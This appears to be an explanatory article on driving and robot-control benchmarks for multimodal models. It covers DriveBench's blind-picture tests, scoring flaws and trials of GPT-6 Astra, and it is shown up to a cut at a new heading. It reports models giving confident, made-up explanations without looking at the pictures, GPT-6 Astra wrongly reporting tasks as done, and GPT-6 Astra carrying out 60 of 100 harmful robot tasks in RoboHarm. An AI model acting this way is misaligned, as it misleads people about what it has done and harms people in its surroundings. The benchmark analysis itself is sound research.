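Driving benchmarks ask a multimodal model what is on the road, what other road users will do, what the car should do and why. A model can often give a plausible answer without looking, because advice like "Slow down and watch for pedestrians" is good on almost any street. The blind test of NVIDIA's public questions didn't cover the company's 100 questions about driving. *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) introduced DriveBench, a benchmark built around this kind of test.

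### How DriveBench works

The pictures come from nuScenes, a collection of drives in Boston and Singapore recorded with six cameras around the car. An earlier project, DriveLM, added questions and answers to these recordings. Xie and colleagues chose 200 moments from DriveLM, with 1,261 questions.

| Task | Questions | Format | Typical question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 400 | Half multiple choice, half open | Is that car going ahead, turning left or turning right? |
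| Prediction | 61 | Open | Will that object cross the car's path? |
| Planning | 600 | Open | What could the car do that would cause a collision? |
| Behaviour | 200 | Multiple choice | How fast is the car going, and which way is it steering? |

By default, the models get still pictures of a single moment. Each picture has a clean version and 15 damaged ones, with effects such as snow, darkness, water on the lens, motion blur and camera failure. That makes 200 × 6 × 16 = 19,200 pictures. In another condition, every picture is black, so the model has only the text.

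Xie and colleagues tested GPT-4o, nine open general models and two models trained for driving. They asked for an explanation with every answer, and GPT-3.5 Turbo graded the responses out of 100.

### Scores without pictures

This table gives the grades for clean, damaged and black pictures, in that order. DriveLM is the driving model trained on the project's own questions.

| Task | GPT-4o | Qwen2-VL-72B | DriveLM |
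|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 35.4 / 35.3 / 36.5 | 30.1 / 26.9 / 17.7 | 16.9 / 16.0 / 8.8 |
| Prediction | 51.3 / 49.9 / 49.1 | 49.4 / 43.5 / 5.6 | 44.3 / 39.7 / 4.7 |
| Planning | 75.8 / 75.4 / 73.2 | 61.3 / 63.1 / 53.4 | 68.7 / 67.6 / 65.2 |
| Behaviour | 45.4 / 44.3 / 50.0 | 51.3 / 49.8 / 39.5 | 42.8 / 40.4 / 27.8 |

GPT-4o kept about 96% of its grade on the open prediction and planning questions when it had no pictures. The other two models lost nearly all of theirs on prediction. Models kept their scores most often on perception, where seven of the 12 scored higher without pictures than with them.

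People's score on the behaviour questions fell from 69.5 to 54.1 when the pictures were damaged, though they answered questions about only 15 of the 200 moments.

The multiple-choice questions about perception show more clearly what happened, because the quality of an explanation can't raise the score:

| Model | With pictures | Without pictures |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0 | 59.5 |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5 | 58.5 |
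| Qwen2-VL-7B | 59.0 | 56.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0 | 34.5 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 60.0 | 23.5 |
| Phi-3 | 54.5 | 17.5 |
| People | 93.3 | – |

Random guessing among three options would score 33%, but "going ahead" is the right answer to half of these questions, and LLaVA-1.5 got its 50% by choosing it every time. GPT-4o's 59% with pictures is only 9 points higher, with a margin of error of 7, so its score had little room to fall when the pictures were removed. The table is therefore better evidence that these models made little use of the pictures to begin with than that they could answer well without them.

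The same problem is worse in the behaviour questions. GPT-4o got 25.5% of them right with pictures and 24.0% without. Guessing would get about 25%, so we can't tell from these scores whether it used the pictures when it had them.

Qwen2-VL-72B and Phi-3 scored well below chance without pictures. The scores don't show whether the models refused to answer, as a driving assistant should when its cameras fail, or wrongly guessed that cars were turning.

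Still pictures can also lack the information needed to answer a question. Xie and colleagues left out some questions about turning cars because the only clue was an indicator light or movement over time. In a supplementary test, they also gave Qwen2-VL-7B the two previous frames, and its advantage over answering without pictures rose from 2.5 points to 9.5. Removing the pictures had a larger effect on another dataset, BDD-OIA, where Phi-3.5's score for predicting actions fell from 29.1 to 15.4.

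### A car at (480, 520)

One question is whether the object at (480, 520) in the front picture is going ahead, turning left or turning right. With the picture, the model answers that a car is going ahead because it is in the middle of its lane and facing forward. Without the picture, the model gives the same answer, explaining that the coordinates are near the centre of the image, that an object there is probably a vehicle on the road, and that the vehicle is most likely going ahead.

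The second answer is correct, and its explanation sounds carefully reasoned. But nuScenes pictures are 1,600 pixels wide, so the point is well to the left of the centre. The model got this basic fact wrong and still chose the right option, because most cars on most roads are going ahead.

The coordinates seem to help with such guesses. When Xie and colleagues removed them from the question and drew a red box around the object instead, Qwen2-VL-7B's score with black pictures fell from 56.5% to 50.0%, the same score it would get by always answering "going ahead".

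Models can answer planning questions with even less visual information. Given a badly blurred picture, GPT-4o listed sudden acceleration and a lane change as actions that could cause a collision, and recommended keeping a steady speed and signaling clearly. The grader gave this answer 87 out of 100, although it would suit nearly any vehicle in nearly any traffic.

Damaged pictures don't always lead to such guesses. In a dark scene, GPT-4o correctly identified a bus and a pedestrian, so some of its resilience was real. But responses rarely mentioned poor visibility unless prompted. When the question mentioned the damage, GPT-4o's accuracy on the perception questions fell by 13 points for dark pictures, and LLaVA-NeXT's fell by 32 for snow. Some responses then stated that the picture didn't show enough to tell, which lowers the score but is safer than guessing.

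*RoboDriveVLM* (2025) found that driving models are vulnerable to corrupted prompts. *Probing the Reliability of Driving VLMs* found that minor changes to the input can change a model's answer and, in some cases, make its responses little better than guesses.

### Why the scoring rewards guesses

DriveBench's answers are more balanced than those in DriveLM, its source dataset. In DriveLM, about 78.6% of the answers about the car's own movement are "going straight". A model could get that score on these questions by always giving that answer, so a model that scores 85% has closed only about 30% of the gap between that baseline and a perfect score.

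Training on such data teaches models to answer without relying on the pictures. With its visual features set to zero, the DriveLM model still answered 90.7% of the original perception questions correctly, compared with 95.6% with pictures. Its accuracy on behaviour questions fell more, from 58.8% to 35.9%, so it did use the pictures for some of those.

Open answers bring a different problem, because many driving benchmarks grade them by their similarity to a reference text. ROUGE-L, a common measure, looks for the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, though not necessarily side by side. Suppose the reference is "The car should slow down because the light is red." This table compares two invented answers:

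| Answer | Words in common | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| The car should speed up because the light is green. | 7 of 10 | 0.70 |
| Brake: the signal ahead has turned red. | 2 of 7 | 0.24 |

The answer that would make the car run a red light scores almost three times as high. In DriveBench, the DriveLM model had by far the best ROUGE-L score on the prediction questions, about 0.55, but it scored below GPT-4o and Qwen2-VL-72B when a language model graded the answers. Xie and colleagues conclude that it had mostly learned the answer template in training.

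A language model is a better grader, but its scores depend on how much information it is given about the scene. In one example, the same answer got 86 points when the grader had only the reference answer, 65 when it also had the question, and 60 when it had a description of the object too. Newer tests still have this problem. In DriveLMM-o1, another nuScenes-based set, people check the reference reasoning. *Drive by Hindsight and Foresight* (2026) describes how GPT-4o mini then grades responses on 12 criteria, including risk assessment and traffic rules. Like FoMER's grader, GPT-4o mini is given a reference text but not the pictures.

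### Five cameras removed in 2026

In *Can MLLMs Reason over Surround-View Driving Videos?*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026) ran a partial version of the image-removal test on newer models. Their benchmark, MVDriveBench, has 4,303 questions about short videos that show all six camera views in a grid. They used a Qwen model to select scenes where, based on the front view, a driver would need the other cameras, as when changing lanes. A model then generated the questions, and people removed faulty ones.

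This table gives scores with all six cameras, then with the front camera alone.

| Model | All questions | Tracking objects | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.1 / 78.8 | 61.2 / 59.8 | 94.0 / 92.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 78.3 / 78.4 | 64.3 / 65.2 | 93.9 / 100.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 74.7 / 59.6 | 54.1 / 29.4 | 96.1 / 90.6 |
| GPT-4o | 74.3 / 65.1 | 50.7 / 25.0 | 97.0 / 98.1 |
| InternVL3-78B | 71.2 / 55.6 | 49.2 / 20.6 | 97.2 / 97.0 |
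| Cosmos-Reason1-7B | 45.7 / 44.1 | 15.9 / 12.1 | 98.6 / 97.0 |
| People | 88.5 / – | 90.1 / – | 95.9 / – |

Planning scores hardly change when cameras are missing, much as GPT-4o's planning grade in DriveBench hardly changed when the pictures were removed. NVIDIA's Cosmos-Reason1-7B has the best planning score of all 23 models, and beats people, though it can track almost nothing. Liu and colleagues attribute such scores to "generic driving priors", and no other explanation seems plausible.

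On tracking, GPT-4o, Qwen3.5-397B and InternVL3-78B lost about half their score or more. These models evidently use the side and rear views when a question requires them, which is better than the 2025 results suggest.

The results for GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Pro are harder to interpret because both models lost almost nothing on questions that were supposed to need all six cameras. Either the front view gives a strong model enough evidence, or these models are very good at guessing what the other cameras would show. A run with black pictures would help decide which, but Liu and colleagues always left the front camera on. They also didn't test GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4. GPT-6 Astra's very low blind score in *Humanity's Sixth Sense* shows that visual questions can be written so that a current model needs the picture, but those weren't driving questions.

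Skewed answers also seem to remain. On questions about whether objects match across cameras, Qwen3-VL-30B, Qwen3.5-27B and MiMo-Embodied-7B all scored exactly 14.6%. Three models are unlikely to get the same score unless they gave the same answer to every question. If these are yes/no questions, always giving the opposite answer would score 85.4%, well above GPT-5.5's 76.7%.

### One recorded drive as the answer key

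Better questions would still leave a problem with the key. Many driving tests are open-loop: they compare a model's plan with what one human driver did in the recording. A common measure is the average distance between the planned positions and the recorded ones:

error = (1/*K*) × Σ (distance between planned and recorded position at moment *k*)

*CausalDriveBench* (2026), for example, uses six positions over three seconds. It also asks models about causes, so that researchers can compare the models' answers with the models' plans.

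Suppose the human driver waited behind a parked van, but the other lane was clear. A model that plans to pass the van at 4 metres per second would be 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 metres ahead of the recorded car at half-second intervals. Its average error is 7 metres, although the plan may be safe. Now suppose the driver passed a cyclist with half a metre to spare. A plan that follows the same path but 0.6 metres closer would hit the cyclist, yet its average error is only 0.6 metres.

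Such a test can also reward a planner that makes little use of what the cameras show. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2023) found that planners could match the best results on nuScenes using only the car's own state, such as its speed. A car that has been going straight at 40 kilometres an hour will usually travel about 33 metres in the next three seconds. Rare exceptions, such as a child running into the road, barely affect the average.

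A planner's low error can also depend on the city. In *Locating and Repairing Domain Shift in VLM Trajectory Planning* (Cui, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a planner trained in Boston had an average error of 0.15 metres there and 1.13 metres in Singapore. Singapore drives on the left, so some of the driving patterns that worked in Boston would be wrong there.

Developers have started to score plans in other ways. Alibaba's *Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026) first learns to copy recorded drives, then trains on rewards for avoiding collisions, staying on the drivable area, making progress and matching human preferences. Its developers say they use these rewards because a recording shows only one of several acceptable futures. They report results on tests that use recorded drives, human ratings and simulation.

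### When the car has to move

In a closed-loop test, the model's action changes what it sees next. If the car drifts towards the kerb, the kerb is closer in the next picture, and the model has to correct the mistake. Simulators allow such tests without risking anyone's life.

Removing the pictures has a very different effect here. *AppleVLM* (2026), a driving model that combines cameras, laser scanning, a map-like view and language, scored 59.2 with all its inputs and 2.6 with language alone. The driving score is roughly the share of the route completed multiplied by a factor for avoiding infractions:

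| Input | Route completed | Infraction factor | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 67.1% | 0.89 | 59.2 |
| Language only | 3.2% | 0.80 | 2.6 |

The infraction factor fell only a little, probably because a car that barely moves has few chances to break a rule. The model can't work out where the next bend is from its own sensible-sounding text. The result shows that general knowledge helps little when the car must follow a particular road, though it isn't a clean comparison with DriveBench because AppleVLM had learned to drive with the inputs that the researchers removed.

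Liu and colleagues tested driving and robot models in AlpaSim, a simulator that rebuilds real scenes and renders new camera views as the car moves. Models that answered MVDriveBench's questions better generally drove more safely. For instance, MiMo-VL-7B scored 54.4 on the questions and 0.90 for safety, while Cosmos-Reason2-8B scored 51.3 and 0.89.

The comparison covers only a few models, and Liu and colleagues excluded one, Alpamayo-R1-10B, as an outlier. Alpamayo is a vision-language-action model, which turns images and instructions directly into movements. Its training made it better at predicting actions and worse at answering questions. This exception is at least as informative as the trend because it shows that the two abilities can move in opposite directions.

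A 2026 survey, *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought*, finds that no single benchmark covers all four of reasoning, spatial grounding, whether the reasoning matches the trajectory, and closed-loop safety. Newer benchmarks such as Bench2Drive-VL do run language models in closed-loop tests, and Bench2ADVLM includes physical trials as well as simulation.

#### A Toyota Corolla in a car park

In *DrivingBench*, which is unrelated to DriveBench, Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler (2026) had general models drive a real car. Each model received pictures from a windscreen camera and set the steering and speed of a Toyota Corolla on a 127-metre course marked with cones. The car kept moving while the model computed its answer, so a correct answer could arrive too late. At 2 metres per second, a ten-second delay would take the car 20 metres further.

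Each model had up to three attempts and could learn from the earlier ones. These are the best results:

| Model | Share of the course |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 45% |
| Grok 4.6 | 11% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% |

GPT-6 Astra finished on its second attempt, 4 minutes and 44 seconds after its first command. Its average speed was less than half a metre per second, slower than walking pace. Ramabadran and colleagues estimate that a sixteen-year-old would need well under a minute.

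Eight of the 11 attempts ended at or before the first turn. Some models misjudged which side of a line of cones the lane was on, and others acted on outdated pictures. Grok 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol described their mistakes accurately after each attempt, then drove much the same way again.

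## Testing models by letting them control robots

The car park trial in DrivingBench is one of a growing number of tests in which a general model controls a machine instead of answering questions about one. Here, misjudging distance or contact shows up as a dropped cup or a collision. But success also depends on how the model gives commands, how much time it is allowed and whether it has had demonstrations of the task, so a success rate needs as much explanation as a score on a question benchmark.

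### An early attempt in a simulated arena

In 2024, Mecattaf and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro steer a ball-shaped agent through Animal-AI, a simulated arena whose tasks imitate laboratory experiments on animals. The agent has to reach coloured balls that give a reward, some of them behind walls, up ramps or out of sight. The models wrote short scripts, such as "go forward 5 units" or "turn 90 degrees left". They received one new picture after each script and could write at most 30 scripts per task.

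The test had 40 tasks on ten levels, and each model tried each task three times. The models completed some tasks on the first two levels and had only scattered successes after that. Fifty-nine children aged 6 to 10 had already done the same tasks, and they clearly outperformed the models on six of the ten levels. Showing the models a worked example of an easy task made no notable difference.

The children had finer control, though, because they could correct their course at every moment. A model that turned 180 degrees got no picture of what it passed while turning, and models often lined up with a ball and narrowly missed it. A failure could therefore mean either that the model misunderstood the scene or that it steered badly. Mecattaf and colleagues acknowledge that steering may be the main difficulty on some tasks.

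*EmbodiedBench* (2025) extended this kind of testing to 1,128 tasks in four environments, ranging from planning household chores to choosing single movements.

### GPT-6 Astra on 12 simulated benchmarks

By October 2026, general models could do far more. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (Cai, Wu, Tao and colleagues, 2026), a study on the website of SenseTime's SenseNova project, tested GPT-6 Astra on 12 simulated benchmarks with robot arms, humanoids, multi-fingered hands and mobile robots. In most of these benchmarks, the model receives camera images, outputs where the robot's hand or body should go, and receives new images after the robot moves.

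The protocol gave the model two kinds of help:

- **Preparation.** Before the test, GPT-6 Astra studied demonstrations or practised in training scenes, then wrote a package of notes, code and reference material. On the RoboDojo benchmark, for example, it had ten recordings of most tasks. The researchers then froze the package. Every test run started in a fresh session with the package but without any memory of other runs.
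- **More steps.** Each benchmark limits the number of steps a robot may take. The researchers recorded the result at the usual limit, then allowed up to ten times as many steps. In most benchmarks the robot simply carried on from where it was, so a cup that had fallen over stayed on its side.

The argument for the preparation is that specialised robot models train on the same demonstrations. Extra steps may be warranted because GPT-6 Astra often notices a failed grasp and tries again, and the usual step limit can stop it before it finishes.

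| Benchmark | What the robot does | Best earlier result | Usual limit | Up to ten times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Long++ | Tabletop tasks in clutter | 82.0 | 97.5 | 100.0 |
| LIBERO-PRO | Altered versions of tabletop tasks | 92.6 | 98.3 | 99.3 |
| LIBERO-Ultra-Long | Long chains of tabletop tasks | 44.0 | 82.2 | 98.9 |
| SIMPLE | A humanoid moves objects | 92.5 | 96.3 | 98.8 |
| VLN-CE RxR | Follows route directions indoors | 76.5 | 82.0 | 90.0 |
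| VLN-CE R2R | Follows route directions indoors | 81.3 | 80.0 | 88.0 |
| DexJoCo | Multi-fingered hands use tools | 40.3 | 78.2 | 87.3 |
| RoboDojo | Two arms do 42 varied tasks | 31.4 | 27.6 | 81.9 |
| RoboLab | Varied tasks without demonstrations | 42.9 | 57.1 | 69.2 |
| Bench2Dex | Two multi-fingered hands work together | 25.5 | 25.6 | 61.5 |
| BEHAVIOR | Household chores | 14.8 | 37.0 | – |
| LHPR-VLN | Finds several objects in order | 5.3 | 21.1 | 28.9 |

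The LIBERO tasks are close to solved. On RoboDojo, allowing more steps than the usual limit raised the number of successes from 58 to 172 out of 210, so three quarters of the runs that had failed now succeeded. But earlier systems were tested at the usual limit, where GPT-6 Astra alone was slightly behind the best of them.

GPT-6 Astra did much better when π0.5, a small vision-language-action model trained on RoboDojo, proposed movements for it to accept, change or reject. Together they succeeded in 54.2% of runs at the usual limit, compared with 6.9% for π0.5 alone. GPT-6 Astra with its notes but without π0.5 averaged 29.7% across the same groups of tasks.

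The result on BEHAVIOR is a large advance, but the robot still failed at 63 of 100 household chores. It attempted each chore only once, so the success rate has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points either way. The success rate also depends heavily on the form of the commands. GPT-6 Astra completed 37% of the chores when it specified where the hands should go and left the joint angles to ordinary control software, but only 1% when it had to specify the angle of every joint.

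Long-range navigation had the lowest score, even though the researchers had removed 91 of the 205 routes because a target object was not visible along the reference path. GPT-6 Astra reached 63% of the individual goals but completed only 33 of the remaining 114 routes (29%), each of which had two to four goals. As with the five objects in VABench, errors on individual goals are enough to explain the low completion rate, since a model that reaches each goal 63% of the time would complete a three-goal route about 25% of the time (0.63³).

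The extra steps account for only part of the improvement in the table. GPT-6 Astra completed 24 routes at first and nine more under the larger step limit, but five of those nine took no more than the usual number of steps. Those five successes came on second attempts at failed routes, and the information that plenty of steps remained may also have helped.

#### How much the preparation matters

The researchers ran GPT-6 Astra on four SIMPLE tasks with and without its notes. At the usual limit, the notes raised its successes from 85 to 109 out of 120. In the runs that succeeded both ways, it needed 44% fewer steps with the notes.

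Demonstrations help less when the test tasks differ from them. Eight RoboDojo tasks have no demonstrations of their own, so GPT-6 Astra wrote one general package for them from recordings of the other tasks. With extra steps, it succeeded in 67.5% of these runs, compared with 75% to 97% in the four groups that had demonstrations. The eight tasks may be harder, but the score was also moderate on RoboLab, which offers no demonstrations. The near-perfect results are therefore partly due to how closely the tests resemble the demonstrations.

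### What more time can and can't repair

One RoboDojo task is to hang mugs on pegs. GPT-6 Astra failed all five runs at the usual step limit but succeeded in four when allowed more steps, so it could detect and correct most of its early mistakes.

In the remaining run, the image from the robot's head camera showed the mug's handle overlapping the peg, and GPT-6 Astra took this as evidence that the mug was hanging. It didn't check that the peg went through the handle, and the mug ended up on the table. The model had to judge depth, as in ERQA's question about the can and the steps, but here the robot also had a camera on each wrist, so the model could have checked a second view. A gentle tug on the mug would also have shown whether it was hanging.

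Later in the same run, GPT-6 Astra treated the closing of the robot's fingers as proof that the robot had gripped the mug, although the fingers hadn't touched it. Extra steps don't help when a model has already judged its attempt successful, and they can even do harm. In a jigsaw task, GPT-6 Astra reported that the four pieces formed a rectangle, detected that the run had not ended, and kept adjusting the pieces until it had pulled them apart.

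Raising the step limit to ten times the usual number did not improve GPT-6 Astra's results at pouring liquid into a cup. It succeeded in three of five runs at either limit. In one failed run, the cup tipped over early and the liquid spilled. The model set the cup upright and kept pouring, but it couldn't put the spilled liquid back. Five runs are few, but the contrast with the mugs makes sense, because the model can rehang a badly hung mug.

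Long tasks also give the robot more chances to undo its own work. In one run, it stored a laptop and hung headphones on a stand, then went back to adjust one earcup and pulled the headphones off.

#### The cost in time and tokens

On RoboDojo, the usual limits allow 8 to 76 seconds of robot movement. GPT-6 Astra spent an average of 55 minutes computing within those limits. With the larger limit, an average run took 3 hours and 37 minutes and used 38.6 million tokens. Cai, Wu and colleagues estimate the price at roughly a dollar per million tokens, so a run costs about $39. Since 18% of the runs fail, each success costs about $47.

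The hardest tasks took far more time and money. GPT-6 Astra never completed the task with the laptop and headphones, although each of its five runs took almost 19 hours on average and 138 million tokens, or about $690 in total. Even on LIBERO-Long++, where it rarely fails, a run took nearly an hour. The step limit doesn't account for this time or expense, because the simulator pauses while the model thinks.

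### Trials on eight real robots

A real robot can't pause its surroundings, and it can't always continue after a collision. The same study tested GPT-6 Astra on eight real set-ups, from single arms to a humanoid. The model had no demonstrations, but it had information such as joint limits, and for some robots a person wrote further guidance. Most trials had a one-hour limit instead of a step limit. A person judged the outcome, and an operator could stop the robot at any time.

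The ranges in this table come from Wilson's method because the usual formula for the margin of error doesn't work for such small counts. For no successes in 11 trials, the usual formula would give a margin of zero. The folding row adds up the trials on the three single-arm set-ups.

| Task | Successes | Success rate: 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Picking up and placing rigid objects | 17 of 18 | 74–99% |
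| Folding cloth or towels | 8 of 11 | 43–90% |
| Finding objects and places on wheels | 9 of 23 | 22–59% |
| Inserting a plug | 0 of 11 | 0–26% |

The ranges treat all trials in a table row as equivalent, although the trials used different objects and, in most cases, different robots. The folding result is particularly imprecise because the operators had no common standard for success, and in one set-up they accepted wrinkled cloth with uneven edges.

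Plug insertion shows the clearest gap between simulation and reality. In RoboDojo, GPT-6 Astra plugged in a charger in all five runs with the larger step limit, but it never succeeded on three real arms. The cameras barely showed the pins and socket, and on one arm the model picked up the plug without checking whether that grip would allow insertion. A failed push could also trigger a safety stop, which usually ended the trial, while the simulated robot could keep trying. The real trials also lacked demonstrations, so the comparison doesn't show how much each difference contributed.

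The wheeled robot had no map and no measurement of how far it had actually moved. GPT-6 Astra sometimes lost its heading or forgot that it had already reached the right area. When instructed to pass a chair on the left, it kept checking the side instead of moving on. Better sensors might help it keep its heading, but they wouldn't stop the repeated checking.

#### Looking where it matters

Some of the real trials showed abilities that a fixed set of pictures can't test. With a single arm, GPT-6 Astra failed to put a flower into a vase, because the wrist camera moved with the flower and never showed the mouth of the vase. On a robot with two arms, the model moved the free arm until its camera showed the mouth, then inserted the flower. People who record demonstrations by remote control usually watch the scene themselves, so their recordings rarely contain this kind of movement for a model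 to copy.

Still, this was one run on each robot. The two-armed robot succeeded in all 14 of its runs, but that doesn't establish a success rate either, because the researchers present these runs as demonstrations of what the model can do.

Other results depend on what people contributed or how they counted successes. With a pair of five-fingered hands, GPT-6 Astra failed to grasp a toy in all three trials when it wrote the grasping code itself, and succeeded in all three with code a person had written. In a washing machine test, both runs counted as successes because the robot pressed the right button, but the wash cycle didn't start in either, which the researchers blame on the machine.

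### Three principles for future tests

Cai, Wu and colleagues conclude that harder versions of the current benchmarks wouldn't solve these problems. They propose three changes:

1. Tasks should start from what people need, in the words a person would use.
2. The robot should get no demonstrations of the task or the home, and should learn by exploring.
3. The world should keep running while the model thinks.

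The first principle makes scoring harder, because "make breakfast" has many acceptable results. It also adds unstated requirements, such as closing the fridge, which current tests can miss entirely. In BEHAVIOR's bacon-cooking task, the bacon counts as cooked even if it has burned, and the robot doesn't have to turn off the stove.

The researchers sketch a scoring rule for someone who has to leave in 15 minutes. Toast is worth 0.5, an egg with toast 0.8, and an egg with toast and coffee 1.0. The value stays the same for the first 15 minutes, then falls steadily to zero at 30. If the two parts are multiplied, the value at *t* minutes is

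value = quality × (30 − *t*) / 15, for *t* between 15 and 30

A full breakfast after 24 minutes then scores 1.0 × 6/15 = 0.4, less than plain toast after ten minutes. On the real humanoid, GPT-6 Astra's two successful attempts to pick up a toy and drop it took 75 and 88 minutes, about 90% of which was thinking. Even plain toast would score zero after that long.

To try out the principles, the researchers built a simulated apartment. In one run, GPT-6 Astra opened the fridge to put milk away, then moved on to carrying fruit and left the door open for almost eight minutes. In another, it correctly decided to turn off the burner once an egg had set, but each decision took several seconds. The burner stayed on for about 90 seconds after the egg had set, and the egg charred. These are a few selected cases, so they don't show how common such failures are.

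Scores on a test built this way would depend on the speed of the computers and the load on the model's servers, and a mistake in the simulated physics could look like a mistake by the model. The test would also need to count harm, because a score based only on completed tasks would treat harmful ones as successes. Cai, Wu and colleagues cite a separate test, RoboHarm, in which GPT-6 Astra carried out 60 of 100 deliberately harmful robot-arm tasks and refused two.

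### A simulated humanoid with five practice runs

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026) introduced AA-Robotics-Sim, in which models control a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a head camera. Each model gets five practice runs per task instead of demonstrations, and can keep only the notes and code it writes. It then has ten scored runs with new rooms, lighting, layouts and details, such as a different melody to play. This preparation is closer to the second principle than RoboDojo's, although the practice is for a known task.

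A complete success on a task earns 100 points, and partial progress earns fewer. The overall score is the average over the ten tasks. The definition of success is often strict. When making coffee, the robot has to pour at least 150 millilitres through the filter and spill no more than 5%. When playing chess, it has to find the winning move, make it on the board and let go of the piece.

| Model | Score | Successful runs out of 100 |
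|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 71.0 | 61 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 57.5 | 43 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 53.7 | 41 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's lead of 18 successes over Claude Fable 5.2 is larger than the margin of error of about 14. Both models averaged about 25 points on the runs they failed, so partial credit doesn't explain the lead.

The total combines tasks that the model has mastered with tasks that it can hardly do. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run at playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart at a conveyor. Like every model tested, it also walked to its goal in every run without disturbing the packages around it. These four tasks account for 40 of its 61 successes. It succeeded in 21 of the 60 runs on the other six tasks.

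The models commonly failed at loading. In 90 runs across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack. In the laundry task, no model finished a run with any items in the washing machine. Softness can't fully explain these failures, because plates are rigid, although the models also handled cloth less reliably than rigid objects on the real robots. A plate has to fit between the bars of a rack at the right angle, so loading one is more like inserting a plug than putting a block in a box.

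*Embodied First Exam* (November 2026) covers 47 robots of nine types and tests general coding agents without modifying them. Most tests limit the model to commands chosen in advance, but here the agent reads the robot's control interface, chooses how to control the robot, tries its method and revises it. That choice can affect the results, since in BEHAVIOR the same model completed 1% or 37% of the chores depending on the form of its commands.

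### Do good answers predict good control?

Testing a model with a set of questions is much cheaper than having it control a robot. In *Static and Plugged*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) replace interactive tests with static scenes, citing cost as the reason. They tested 19 multimodal models and 11 vision-language-action models on these scenes. The substitution works only if models that do well on the scenes also do well when they have to act.

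Results so far are mixed on whether models that answer benchmark questions better also control robots better. In AlpaSim, models that gave better answers generally drove more safely, with one model excluded. But GPT-4o, which scored about half as high on VSI-Bench as SenseTime's spatially trained model, controlled a simulated arm better.

Models with similar question scores can also differ greatly in how well they control robots. On NVIDIA's 510 public questions, GPT-6 Astra scored only one point higher than Claude Opus 5.5. Earlier work cited by Cai, Wu and colleagues reports that GPT-6 Astra ranked first among the public entries on RoboDojo, while other leading language models succeeded in fewer than 2% of trials. Those models may not have included Claude Opus 5.5, so the comparison is loose.

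A more basic obstacle is that a model has one score on a given question set, while its success at controlling a robot also depends on its setup. At RoboDojo's usual limit, GPT-6 Astra averaged 9.7% when it specified joint angles, 15.6% when it specified hand positions and 54.2% when it had notes and a helper. A question-set score could at best predict how models compare when they all use the same commands, notes and time.

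#### Robots that follow habits instead of instructions

Models can also use shortcuts to pass control tests. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), from Peking University, Tsinghua University and BeingBeyond, introduced BeTTER, which changes familiar tasks to find out what a robot model has really learned. It has ten basic tasks and 60 variations. The variations move the objects, combine known steps in a new order, swap in objects that look similar, or make the task longer.

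One task has a red object and a blue object, one above the other. The instruction names the object to grasp by its position or its colour. All the objects and places were in the training data, and the models could already perform the movements, so a wrong choice points to a failure to follow the instruction. The table shows how often each model grasped the right object. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

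| Model | "Top" | "Bottom" | "Red" | "Blue" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 65 | 50 | 70 | 35 |
| GR00T-N1.6 | 100 | 100 | 5 | 5 |
| Being-H0.5 | 100 | 30 | 95 | 45 |

GR00T-N1.6, a model from NVIDIA, followed the position words perfectly but almost always got the colours wrong, so its 52.5% average over the four columns only looks like guessing. In training, the word "red" had been paired with downward movement, and the model still moved down when the red object was on top. Being-H0.5 tended to take the upper object regardless of the instruction. π0.5's results are hard to tell from guessing if each figure comes from 20 attempts, as the percentages suggest.

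Another task concerns the order of steps. The models had learned to pack a burger and then fries, and to pack a burger and then a drink. When the instruction was to pack fries and then a drink, they tended to reach for the burger, because every training example had started that way. They had also learned to move on to the fries when one burger was left, so they skipped packing the burger if a run began with only one.

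This is the same weakness that lets a driving model answer "going ahead" without a picture, but here it affects how a robot arm moves. A benchmark that keeps the training layout can't detect it. The results apply to vision-language-action models, which learn their movements from recordings. GPT-6 Astra's notes also come from recordings, and BeTTER's variations would be a good way to test whether the notes create similar habits.

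The study also offers a reason why a model can answer questions well but control a robot poorly. Turning a multimodal model into a fast robot controller involves compressing it and reducing the detail in its visual input, and the researchers attribute part of the failure to this step. A model that answers questions well could therefore lose some of that ability in the conversion. The researchers add that training on embodied reasoning questions can raise scores on such questions without a matching improvement in predicting actions.

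#### What a fair comparison would need

To measure the link between question answering and robot control directly, researchers would need to test many models on both under the same conditions. Three models aren't enough, since two unrelated tests would rank them in the same order one time in six. With ten models, the correlation would have to exceed about 0.63 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. *Embodied4C* (2025) comes closer to this because it tests semantic, spatial, temporal and physical reasoning in a closed loop, with ground vehicles, drones and robot arms.

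Questions about the robot's own situation would probably predict its performance better than questions about someone else's video. Before GPT-6 Astra let go of the mug, a tester could have asked whether the peg went through the handle, and a wrong answer would have predicted the failure. GPT-6 Astra charred the egg even though it could identify when to turn off the burner, so a test would also have to measure how long the answer took.

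## How these tests differ from mathematics and coding tests

GPT-6 Astra has solved almost every problem in one of the hardest mathematics tests, yet it mistook a mug touching a peg for one hanging on it. The contrast partly reflects the model's abilities and partly the tests themselves. Mathematics and coding tests differ from video tests in where their correct answers and training material come from and in how they are marked.

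### A program, a proof and a puncture

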